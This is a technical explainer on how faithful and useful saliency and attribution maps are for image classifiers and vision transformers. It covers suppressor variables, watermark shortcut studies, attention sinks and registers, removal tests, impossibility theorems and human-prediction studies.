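The best model is $f = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers $s$ exactly. In the earlier example of a watermark across a dog's ear, $x_1$ would be the brightness of the covered fur and $x_2$ the brightness that the watermark adds. If $s = 1$ and $d = 3$, the inputs are 4 and 3 and the output is 1:

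| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Informative about $s$ by itself? | Yes | No |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −3 |
| Drop in output when set to zero | 4 | −3 |

Gradient times input exactly matches the effect of removal, so it is faithful to the model. It also gives a large value to an input that by itself reveals nothing about the answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that for a linear model, the importance scores from gradient methods and LRP reduce to the model's weights, so they inevitably mark suppressors.

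A suppressor differs from a confounded feature, such as a hospital's marker that appears mostly on the X-rays of sick patients. A network that relies on the marker may fail at another hospital. A suppressor is not associated with the diagnosis and usually helps the network. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) points out that attribution methods do not distinguish between the two. Someone who sees a highlighted watermark may therefore mistake a useful feature for a shortcut and remove it.

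*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) defines an important feature as one that is statistically related to the answer. By this definition, many popular methods performed poorly on artificial data with suppressors. The test is fair for someone searching for shortcuts or for the causes of a disease, but it doesn't measure faithfulness, because a faithful map of $f = x_1 - x_2$ has to mark both inputs, including the suppressor $x_2$.

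### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark and colleagues used this definition in their watermark study to investigate what drives attribution in practice. They used 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels, and made three versions of the dataset. One had no watermarks, one had balanced watermarks (on half of each class), and one had class-linked watermarks (on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats). They trained small convolutional networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five random starts.

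They then gave every network the same 1,440 test photographs twice, once with the watermark on all of them and once without it. For each photograph, they measured the watermarked area's relative importance:

$$\text{relative importance} = \frac{\text{average } |a_i| \text{ in the watermarked area}}{\text{average } |a_i| \text{ in the whole image}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the attribution of pixel $i$. A value of 1 means that the area received no more attribution per pixel than the rest of the image. Without the watermark, the average was about 1.0 to 1.2 for every method and kind of training. With the watermark, the averages over cats and dogs were as follows:

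| Method | Class-linked in training | Balanced in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |

Deconvolution is an early method related to guided backpropagation. Gradient SHAP is a randomised variant of integrated gradients. The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative contributions separately.

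The presence of the watermark in the test photograph explained 45% to 67% of the variance in relative importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been linked to a class or balanced across classes in training explained only 2% to 3%. A person looking at one of these heatmaps would have almost no chance of telling whether the watermark was a shortcut or harmless.

Clark and colleagues also applied a Laplace filter, which finds edges by comparing each pixel with its four neighbours and uses no network. The filter gave the watermarked area a relative importance of about 1.7, similar to the values from the attribution methods, and the watermark's presence explained 39% of the variance. They conclude that low-level properties, such as brightness and sharp edges, determine attribution "largely independent of the actual model".

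That conclusion goes too far, because training did make a difference when Clark and colleagues included networks trained without watermarks. Every method assigned the watermark the most attribution in these networks, and the kind of training explained up to 33% of the variance in comparisons with the other networks. The resemblance to an edge filter doesn't prove it either, because convolutional networks detect edges in their early layers and may legitimately use them to classify images. The study also tested only one small network design, with each method at its default settings.

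### Inverted colours and lightness

To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest colour and 1 for the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and networks trained on them performed about as well as before. But the epsilon rule and Gradient SHAP now gave the watermarked area less attribution when the watermark was present. Integrated gradients did the same, except in networks trained without watermarks, which showed no visible change. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still gave the watermark more attribution.

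Much of this reversal probably comes from the baseline. If a bright pixel has the value 0.9 and a gradient of 1, gradient times input gives it an attribution of 0.9. After the inversion, its value is 0.1 and an equivalent network has a gradient of −1 for it, so the attribution shrinks to 0.1 in absolute terms, although the network's behaviour is unchanged. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros has the same property, because the inversion changes the meaning of zero from black to white. The experiment is good evidence that an arbitrary choice of encoding can reverse what a heatmap highlights, but weaker evidence that the maps ignore the network, because comparing a picture with black answers a different question from comparing it with white.

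The lightness study has a similar weakness. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell 15,000 photographs of animals from 15,000 of vehicles, with each pixel described by its hue, lightness and saturation. In the class-linked version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on these photographs used the difference in brightness. They correctly ranked a random pair of photographs, one from each class, 96.8% of the time on similar photographs and 64.3% of the time when brightness no longer depended on the class.

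Four of the five methods gave the lightness channel more attribution in brighter photographs and less in darker ones, regardless of how the network was trained. Methods that multiply by the input or compare it with zero would tend to do this anyway, because a brighter pixel has a larger lightness value. Deconvolution, which doesn't multiply by the input, came closer to the desired behavior. It gave lightness more attribution in both darkened and brightened photographs, but only in networks trained with lightness as a clue to the class.

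### Did the watermark change the output?

Clark and colleagues controlled how informative the watermark was, but they reported only how well each network ranked dogs above cats over whole test sets, not how much the output changed when they added the watermark to a photograph.

Those rankings suggest that the watermark influenced even networks trained on photographs without watermarks. These networks ranked a random dog above a random cat 89.8% of the time without watermarks, 87.1% when half of the photographs had one and 84.7% when most of the dogs and few of the cats did. If the watermark had pushed the output towards "dog", the last figure should have risen, so it probably pushed the output towards "cat", at least on average. The watermark also received more attribution in these networks than in the others, as one would expect if attribution partly tracks influence.

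The attributions for the balanced networks are harder to defend, because the watermark hardly affected these networks' performance but still received about 1.7 times the average attribution. The best defence is that the networks may cancel the watermark internally. In the example with $f = x_1 - x_2$, the disturbance adds 3 to one attribution and −3 to the other, so its total effect is zero. Clark and colleagues took absolute values before averaging, which turns these contributions into 3 + 3 = 6. A brighter watermark would then receive more attribution even if the map described the network's computation perfectly.

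Binder and colleagues, writing before the watermark study, made two points that support this defence. They argued that a faithful map should show strong activations in the early layers even if the later layers change, and that absolute values hide differences that signed values reveal. A conspicuous watermark probably causes strong early activations in all three kinds of network.

Cancellation could explain why the balanced networks' maps mark the watermark, but not why the maps of the class-linked networks, which demonstrably relied on it, mark it only slightly more. The alpha-beta rule came closest to showing the difference. With this rule, adding the watermark raised the area's relative importance by about 1.0 in the class-linked networks and 0.7 in the balanced ones, but the variation between photographs was too large for a single map to be of much use. Clark and colleagues' criticism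 therefore holds when these methods are used to detect shortcuts, even if the maps are faithful in some narrower sense.

Their test photographs could settle more of the dispute, because each exists with and without the watermark. The difference between a network's outputs for the two versions would give the watermark's functional importance in that photograph. The original pixels would replace the watermark, so no black patch or blur would disturb the network. If the signed attributions inside the watermark added up to roughly the difference in outputs, the maps would be faithful to the watermark's total effect, and the remaining problem would be how people read them.

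## Attention maps and important patches in vision transformers

Vision transformers seem to offer a way around attribution methods, because they already compute weights that anyone can draw as a heatmap. In each layer, several attention heads work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every token. If $q_i$ is the query of token $i$, $k_j$ and $v_j$ are the key and value of token $j$, and $d$ is the length of the query and key lists, the head's output for token $i$ is

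$$o_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j, \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_l e^{q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d}}}$$

The attention weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1 over $j$ for each $i$. To make an attention map, researchers usually take the class token's weights on the patches in the last layer, average them over the heads and arrange them in the image's patch grid. This takes only one forward pass.

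### Why a weight is not an effect

An attention map leaves out the value vectors. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.7 on a patch of sky and 0.2 on a dog's face, but the sky's value vector has length 0.1 and the face's has length 5. The sky then contributes a vector of length 0.07 and the face one of length 1. Kobayashi et al. (2020) made this point about language models in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*. When they included the length of the transformed vectors, the special tokens in BERT contributed much less than earlier studies of its attention weights had suggested.

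A large contribution may not affect the answer either, because later layers might not use it and contributions from different patches can cancel. The map is also the same for every class. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) makes maps class-specific by combining relevance propagation with gradients in every head.

Still, *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) points out that attention weights control how much of each patch's value enters the output, so patches with larger weights should tend to have larger effects when removed.

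### Attention rollout

By the last layer, the token at the sky's position may contain information from the dog's face. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed, tries to trace the weights back to the original patches. It averages the heads in each layer and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)} \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad \tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2} A^{(l)} + \tfrac{1}{2} I$$

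The identity matrix $I$ stands for what each token keeps of itself, because a skip connection adds a layer's input to its output.

Suppose that in the first of two layers, the sky token puts 0.8 of its attention on the face token and 0.2 on itself, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token puts 0.9 of its attention on the sky token and 0.1 on the face token. The last-layer map gives the sky token nine times the weight of the face token. Rollout treats 40% of the sky token as coming from the face. It therefore gives the sky 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the face 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.23.

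Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small language model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each word in turn and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Last-layer attention had an average rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.71 for rollout. First-layer attention reached 0.69, probably because information from different tokens had not yet mixed. On a second language model, they compared the weights with input gradients instead, and both last-layer attention (0.09) and rollout (0.13) correlated weakly with the gradients.

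Rollout still ignores the value vectors and the processing between attention layers. It also assumes that the residual connection contributes exactly half of each token's output in every layer.

### Background patches with information about the whole image

Some patch tokens lose much of the information about their own patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed isolated bright spots in the attention maps of several transformers, often on plain background. In the largest version of DINOv2, a network trained without labels, the tokens at these spots had output vectors about ten times as long as the others. These high-norm tokens made up about 2% of the patch tokens and emerged around layer 15 of 40. They appeared on patches that closely resembled their neighbours, so the network could discard those patches' content without losing much information.

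Darcet and colleagues then trained simple linear models to predict various things from a single token:

| Predicted from one token | Accuracy with an ordinary patch token | Accuracy with a high-norm patch token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| ImageNet class | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Type of car | 10.8% | 85.2% |

A token at a patch of empty road can thus contain information that identifies a car elsewhere in the photograph. If the attention map highlights that patch, the class token may be collecting information about the car, and the road itself may not matter. The linear models show what information the tokens contain, but not whether the network uses it.

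### Registers

To remove the high-norm patches, Darcet and colleagues trained networks with a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the image. The network can use them for internal computation and discards them at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared and the attention maps became smoother, while classification accuracy hardly changed. On one set of photographs, the score of an object-finding method that uses patch features rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

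Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add a register without retraining. They traced OpenCLIP's high-norm tokens to about ten neurons. They could move these tokens anywhere in the image by copying the neurons' highest activations to chosen positions and setting their activations to zero elsewhere. Moving the high-norm tokens to an extra token outside the image, which serves as the register, cleaned up the attention maps and left OpenCLIP's ImageNet accuracy at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off entirely reduced accuracy by about 20%.

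This is strong evidence that the marked patch and the computation at its position can differ in importance. The network needs a token to hold the high-norm activations, but it doesn't have to be the background patch that the attention map marks.

### Which networks need registers

Darcet and colleagues associated high-norm tokens with large, well-trained networks. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) confirmed most of the earlier results for the largest DINOv2, but they also found high-norm tokens in small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, which is trained with class labels. The original DINO and the two smaller versions of DINOv2 did not have them.

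They also found that in DINOv2-L, the second-largest version they tested, a token could dominate the attention map without its output vector having an unusually high norm. An attention map can therefore have misleading bright spots even when the output norms look normal.

High-norm tokens behaved differently in Swin and PVT, two transformer designs that reduce an image's resolution in stages. In Swin, they preserved more of their own patch's pixels than ordinary tokens did. In PVT, they were worse for predicting the image's class, but a linear model could predict their position with 100% accuracy. This may be only because they always appear in the same place.

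Neither study tested registers in Swin or PVT, so neither shows whether these designs need them. Baxevanakis and colleagues could obtain pretrained networks with registers only for DINOv2. Registers raised DINOv2's ImageNet accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points at all four model sizes, including the two without high-norm tokens.

### What attention sinks contribute

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention from many other tokens. Sinks can form because a head's attention weights must add up to 1, even when the head has nothing useful to add, so the weight has to go somewhere. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that two different computations can produce the same attention pattern. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing, but if it has an ordinary length, the head adds nearly the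 same vector to every token, which can spread information across the image.

The largest DINOv2 model has both kinds of sink. Most sinks in the early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length. In networks with registers, the registers took over most of both functions.

Fesser and colleagues also set the sinks' near-zero values to exactly zero, which barely changed the network's final patch tokens. Blocking attention to the same sinks did change them, probably because the blocked attention moved to tokens with ordinary values. This complicates removal tests that use attention masking, because an empty patch can seem important when removing it redirects attention.

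Sinks also distort attention maps in vision-language models, which pass patch tokens to a language model that answers questions about the image. The maps usually show how much attention each patch receives from the words of the question or answer. *See What You Are Told* (2025) attributes the sinks among the patches to a mechanism inherited from the language model, and *VisiPruner* (2025) found that the sinks' value vectors are unusually small.

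Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, tested ten vision-language models on questions about a particular object. In seven, attention sinks outside that object held between a quarter and four fifths of all attention to the image. In four of those seven, they could remove the sinks by editing their keys without changing their values. Before the edit, the sinks held 29–77% of the attention to the image at the layer where they were strongest, but supplied only 3–16% of the attention output. After the edit, that attention went back to a sink in the text, and accuracy changed by at most three percentage points.

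The edit changed the attention maps much more than the answers. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the most-attended patch was never on the object in question before the edit, but was on it in 47% of images afterwards. The other three models with sinks belong to the Gemma-4 family, where the sinks have ordinary values and dominate the output of their layers, so ignoring them would probably discard something that affects the answer.

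### Removing features from registers and patches

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, compared the importance of registers and high-norm patches in DINOv2. They trained sparse autoencoders to split tokens from layer 8 into a few learned features. For each image, they set the five most active features to zero, put the reconstructed tokens back into the network and measured how far its representation moved from the original. They repeated this with the five least active features:

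| Tokens altered | Drop in cosine similarity, five most active features removed | Five least active features removed |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | 48.17% | 47.05% |
| High-norm patches | 0.31% | 0.28% |
| All tokens, network without registers | 0.65% | 0.30% |
| All tokens, network with registers | 7.86% | 7.39% |

Varma and colleagues conclude that register features are about 150 times as important as high-norm patch features for keeping the representation stable. However, the damage to the registers is nearly the same whichever features are removed, so the result is not evidence that the most active features are especially important.

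The design may explain much of this similarity. The paper's training summary gives six active features per token. If the "bottom five" are the weakest of these six, they share four features with the top five. If they include inactive features, setting those to zero changes nothing, and the damage must come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. The reconstructed registers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. Inserting the reconstructed registers with no features removed would show how much damage the reconstruction does by itself.

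A simpler experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Varma and colleagues replaced whole registers with their average values. Replacing one of the four lowered the similarity by only about 0.01, but replacing a second brought the drop to about 0.50. The registers therefore matter in this network and can partly substitute for one another.

The comparison with high-norm patches is much weaker. The registers and the patches come from two separately trained networks, and the experiment covers only one layer. Both networks are the small version of DINOv2, in which Darcet and colleagues and Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm tokens. Varma and colleagues took the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms, which may be fairly ordinary tokens in this network. The 0.31% is therefore weak evidence about the high-norm tokens of larger networks.

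### Removing objects from scenes

A more direct way to test attention maps is to remove objects from the image. In *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026) took 307 photographs of complex scenes and used an image generator to make 1,306 altered versions, each with one object removed and the background filled in. They asked 19 vision-language models for five one-sentence descriptions of each version.

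They call their measure of an object's importance counterfactual semantic saliency. It is functional importance with the meaning of the description as the output. If $e_1, \dots, e_5$ are the sentence embeddings of the five descriptions of the original scene, $e'_1, \dots, e'_5$ are those of the five descriptions without object $o$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity, then the score is 1 minus the average similarity over all 25 pairs:

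$$\text{CSS}(o) = 1 - \frac{1}{25} \sum_{j,k} s(e_j, e'_k)$$

For one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, they compared these scores with three kinds of heatmap. They made a map for every word or word part in the description, kept the highest value at each position across the maps, and scored each object by the highest value inside its outline. Kendall's rank correlation between the two sets of scores, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse order, averaged −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for an attention-guided variant of Grad-CAM. Ignoring ties, −0.34 means that about two thirds of the pairs of objects were in the opposite order under raw attention.

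Random maps would give an average correlation of about 0, so a consistently negative one needs an explanation, and Wen and colleagues don't give one. Sinks may contribute, since Zhang and colleagues found that sinks held 73% of the attention to the image in Qwen3-VL-4B. But they would have to fall more often on unimportant objects to make the correlation negative. Taking the maximum over all words also lets a map for "the" or "is" determine an object's score.

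Some disagreement would also be legitimate. A model may use an object when describing the original scene but infer it from the surroundings when it is missing, so removing it changes little. The attention comparison covers only one small model. Repeating it after removing the sinks would show how much of the mismatch they cause.

The study also collected 16,603 descriptions from 227 people. The models agreed with people on the most important object in 57–65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed with each other in 73%. Large, central and visually conspicuous objects affected the models' descriptions more than people's, while the presence of a person affected people's descriptions more. In one scene, removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions the most, but none of the models ranked it first. The gap between models and people remained when Wen and colleagues changed the image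 generator or the sentence embeddings, but these checks did not cover the attention maps.

### Where attention maps do well

Attention maps can locate objects well. In *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026) kept every patch with above-average attention in the last-layer map of a DINOv2 network with registers. On 4,276 photographs, the intersection over union was 63.7%, although the network had not been trained on object outlines. An extra training objective raised this to 67.3% but lowered classification accuracy from 82.6% to 81.8%. The original network's attention heads mostly favour the centre of the image, so a central region would be a useful baseline.

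Removal tests are better evidence of faithfulness. On the wafer images of Jia and colleagues, rollout had a deletion area of 0.221 (lower is better), compared with 0.480 for a random order and 0.492 for Grad-CAM on the same transformer. Last-layer attention scored 0.367, so tracing the weights through all the layers helped. These figures come from setting pixels to zero, and the study's ranking of network families changed when it used blur instead. But both kinds of attention map also beat a random order on the breast MRI scans, where the removal test used attention masking.

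Doing better than a random order is a weak test of a patch ranking. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) set patches to zero from most to least important and then in reverse, and subtracted the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A random ranking would average 0. On ImageNet, rollout scored 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34 and the best method 0.38. On a two-class test of VOC photographs, rollout scored 0.15 and relevance propagation 0.40. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating attention maps as qualitative and measuring a patch's influence by discarding its token.

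Results for vision-language models vary even more. In *DEX-AR*, Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell. On ImageNet photographs, raw attention ranked second of eight methods with LLaVA-1.5 and last with Florence-2. Raw attention was therefore one of the better guides to which pixels affected LLaVA-1.5's answers, even though its maps overlapped less with object outlines than those of the five other methods in a separate localisation test.

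## What a mismatch allows one to conclude about a model

Suppose a heatmap for "pomeranian" marks the dog's face, but covering the face with a black square hardly changes the network's output, while covering a patch of lawn changes it a lot. The map may be wrong, but the mismatch could also come from the choice of thresholds, the use of a black square, redundant evidence, or a difference between what the map and the test measure. Each explanation can be checked separately, and it makes sense to start with the check that takes the least work.

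### Checks for low agreement

If the face and the lawn have similar values in one of the maps, a small change in that map's threshold can turn a match into a mismatch. Comparing the maps at many thresholds, with the base rate beside each precision, shows whether the mismatch depends on a particular threshold and requires no further runs of the network.

The size of a region can also hide a difference between networks. In *Explanation Alignment*, Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan trained three networks to detect smiles, all with an accuracy of 92% or 93%. The highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the mouth in 84% of photographs for one network and in 0.2% for another, which favoured the nose. But it fell on the skin in over 99% of photographs for all three, probably because the skin region is so large.

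The map and the test may also measure different things. A gradient map describes the effect of slightly changing the face, while covering it with a black square shows the effect of removing it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces several well-known failures of attribution methods to this kind of confusion. To check for it, one can compute the map for the exact output that the test measures and make the test's change the same size as the one the map describes.

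One can check whether the black square caused the mismatch by repeating the test with other replacements and covering random regions of the same size. If black squares lower the output wherever they are placed, but an attention mask lowers it only when applied to the face, the black squares caused the mismatch.

To test for redundancy, one can cover the face together with other parts that might identify the dog, such as its tail, and check whether the output falls.

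If none of this explains the mismatch, the map is the most likely cause. One can check by scoring maps from other methods with the same image, output, replacement and thresholds. If another map predicts the effects of removal well, the test works and the problem lies in the first map.

A method can also be tried on a model whose workings are known. *ShapBPT* (2026), which computes Shapley values for regions that follow the contours in an image, uses an artificial model for this purpose. If $G$ is the set of pixels in the object and $S$ is the set of visible pixels, the model's output is

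$$\nu(S) = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}$$

In this model, every object pixel matters equally and no other pixel matters, so any error in the map comes from the attribution method. On 574 photographs, regions that followed the contours gave better maps than the simpler divisions tested, with the same number of model runs. A method that passes this test could still fail on a real network, because this model has no redundancy or saturation.

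### Checks for high agreement

High agreement between a saliency map and the removal test can be misleading too. The dog's face may be both the evidence the network uses and the most conspicuous and central part of the photograph. A map that marked only edges, or only the centre, would then agree with the removal test without reflecting anything about the network.

One check is to score an edge filter, a gaze model and a central spot against the same measured importance. An attribution map's agreement with that measure is good evidence about the network only if the map scores higher than all three. Another check is to use photographs in which the conspicuous and important parts differ, like the truck with the banner of peppers. Clark and colleagues found that their maps marked a watermark whether or not it was informative, so they recommend re-examining earlier successes of attribution maps.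 Their main example is a network that told horses from cars, where a map appeared to show that the network relied on a photographer's watermark.

A stronger check keeps the images fixed and changes the network. Bang and colleagues added a small coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. They trained one network on pictures where the colour matched the digit and another where the colours were random:

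| Network | Accuracy, colours match digits | Accuracy, random colours | Highest point of map on digit | Highest point of map on square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with matching colours | 99.6% | 46.1% | 4.8% | 93.7% |
| Trained with random colours | 98.1% | 98.1% | 69.9% | 0.0% |

The square was equally conspicuous for both networks, so its appearance and position can't explain why only one network's maps marked it. That network's accuracy fell when the colours were random, which confirms that it relied on the square. Plain gradients detected the shortcut, but this was an easy case because the square's colour predicted the digit perfectly and the square did not overlap the digit.

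A saliency map and a removal test can agree because they share a flaw, for example if both rely on covering parts of the image with black squares. Testing the map with something other than black squares would reveal this.

### The impossibility theorems

Even a correctly computed map can be useless for some questions about a model. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove this for attribution methods that are both complete (the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline) and linear. If $\phi_i(f)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ under model $f$, linearity means that

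$$\phi_i(af + bh) = a\,\phi_i(f) + b\,\phi_i(h)$$

Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorems also assume that the range of possible models is moderately rich, an assumption that neural networks easily satisfy.

A model with a single input shows the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1. The first model is $f(x) = x$. The second rises three times as steeply until $x = 2/3$ and then falls at the same rate:

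| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution | Gradient at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | −3 |

With only one input, completeness fixes the attribution at $f(1) - f(0) = 1$ for both models. But slightly increasing the input raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell which will happen.

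Suppose this person answers "it will rise" with probability $q$ whenever the attribution is 1. They will be right with probability $q$ for the first model and $1 - q$ for the second. These two rates are the sensitivity and specificity of the guess, and they add up to 1, the same as for a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general version:

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

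The same thing can happen with images. If a model adds up a separate function of each pixel, integrated gradients and SHAP treat every pixel like the single input above. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their results to questions about how a model responds to small changes, whether it relies on a spurious feature, and how a person could change an input to get a different decision. Their tests of the methods on images also gave results close to chance.

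The theorems prove that, in the worst case, models with identical attributions can behave differently, but they don't show that this is typical of trained networks. The image experiments suggest that the problem also occurs in practice, though attributions could still be informative about many particular networks and questions.

The result also does not apply to some questions. A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so the attribution shows how the output responds to any change. For very small changes, the gradient gives the right answer, as the last column of the table shows. Anyone who can run the model can also try an input of 1.1. Bilodeau and colleagues show that once someone has defined the question precisely, they can answer it by running the model repeatedly, and that this simple approach can outperform more complicated attribution methods.

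### Chest X-rays and radiologists' outlines

When an attribution map is compared with an expert's outline instead of the result of a removal test, a mismatch may also arise because the network doesn't use the outlined region. One example is a benchmark on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. Two radiologists outlined 10 kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a medical device, on 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human score for comparison. The benchmark covered seven attribution methods and three convolutional network designs, and combined 30 trained copies of a network for each set of maps.

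Grad-CAM did best overall among the saliency methods, but its average IoU with the first group of radiologists' outlines was 24.0% lower than the second group's. The highest point of its map fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the point the second group chose. The largest gap was for lung lesions, where Grad-CAM's IoU was 76.2% lower. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was more than twice the second group's.

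The mismatch is most puzzling for medical devices. The network ranked a randomly chosen X-ray with a device above one without a device 96.9% of the time, but the highest point of the map fell on the device in 35.5% of cases, and the average IoU was 0.163. The network might be detecting something that tends to accompany devices, or it might be using the devices themselves and the map fails to show it.

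This result could mean that the map is inaccurate, that the network uses the wrong evidence, or both. The outlines can't distinguish between these explanations. A coarse map is a plausible cause, because on an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each Grad-CAM cell covers a square roughly 140 pixels on each side. Grad-CAM also did worse on small, elongated and irregular findings, as a coarse map would, but small findings may also be harder for the network to use. Digitally removing the device and running the network again would be much more informative than another outline.

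Overlap is also not a reliable way to choose between networks. Bang and colleagues compared 195 ImageNet classifiers and found that some accurate networks had low overlap while some less accurate ones had high overlap. The average IoU ranged from 0 to 0.2 with plain gradients and from 0.1 to 0.6 with Grad-CAM, so scores from different attribution methods aren't comparable.

### When maps help people predict a model

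A map can also be faithful without being much use to anyone. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured usefulness by asking whether maps helped people predict a network's answers. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks:

- telling huskies from wolves, with a network that relied on the background
- telling two families of plants apart by their leaves, which is hard for people without training
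- telling kit foxes from red foxes, two classes that the network often confused

In each of three sessions, participants studied five pictures with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. Some participants also saw attribution maps while studying, but nobody saw maps during the test. In the wolf and fox tasks, the network was wrong about half of the pictures, so participants who correctly named the animal each time would predict its answers badly.

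The usefulness of a map is the accuracy of people who studied with it divided by the accuracy of people who studied without one:

$$\text{utility} = \frac{P(\text{correct prediction after studying with maps})}{P(\text{correct prediction after studying without maps})}$$

The scores, averaged over the three sessions, were:

| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
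| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Visual saliency, as a control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With the wolves, Grad-CAM helped most. After the last session, people who had studied with it predicted 84.1% of the network's answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. Occlusion and SmoothGrad also helped significantly. With the leaves, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly, while no method helped with the foxes. The visual saliency maps, which contain no information about the network, made little difference or slightly lowered accuracy, so the benefit of the attribution maps did not come just from having a heatmap.

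Colin and colleagues found that deletion scores did not predict usefulness, and that some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. This is a reason not to use deletion scores to measure usefulness, but it doesn't prove that faithfulness is unimportant. The comparison covers only six methods and three tasks, and they note that deletion favours methods that use the same replacement value as the metric does.

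Colin and colleagues explain the fox result by suggesting that an attribution map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A map can mark a fox's ears without revealing whether the network responds to their size, shape or colour. In the wolf task, by contrast, a marked patch of snow is easy to interpret. To test this, they measured how similar the marked regions of the two classes looked. The more similar the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the foxes had high similarity under every method. The three tasks differ in many other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Interventions could show what the network responds to. For example, one could change the colour of the ears while keeping their shape, then do the reverse, and compare the effects on the output.

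### Showing people only the attributed pixels

MAPS, a method developed by Muzellec and colleagues, uses attribution maps to study human vision. It keeps the pixels that a network's map ranks highest, hides the rest, and tests whether people still recognise the object. Participants saw each picture for a tenth of a second and then chose between two objects.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure here. When Muzellec and colleagues removed the background and kept the whole object, people were right 93% of the time, but they often found different pictures difficult than they had with the background present. The correlation in difficulty between the two conditions was only 0.38. The researchers therefore also measured this correlation, which they call consistency.

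The first test of the method used networks, whose maps could be compared directly. Attribution methods that produced more similar maps for ResNet-50 and a similar network also tended to produce more similar patterns of errors on masked pictures (correlation 0.70).

Fifty-six people viewed 40 pictures through masks made from a ConvNeXt network's gradients, averaged over noisy copies of each picture. Accuracy stayed at or above 84% even with 5% of the pixels visible, and consistency never fell below 0.40. An older technique called Bubbles reveals random spots and records which ones help people. It took about 36,000 trials to find the useful regions of the same pictures. People were more accurate with the ConvNeXt masks than with those from Bubbles, but the advantage in consistency was less certain (p = 0.07).

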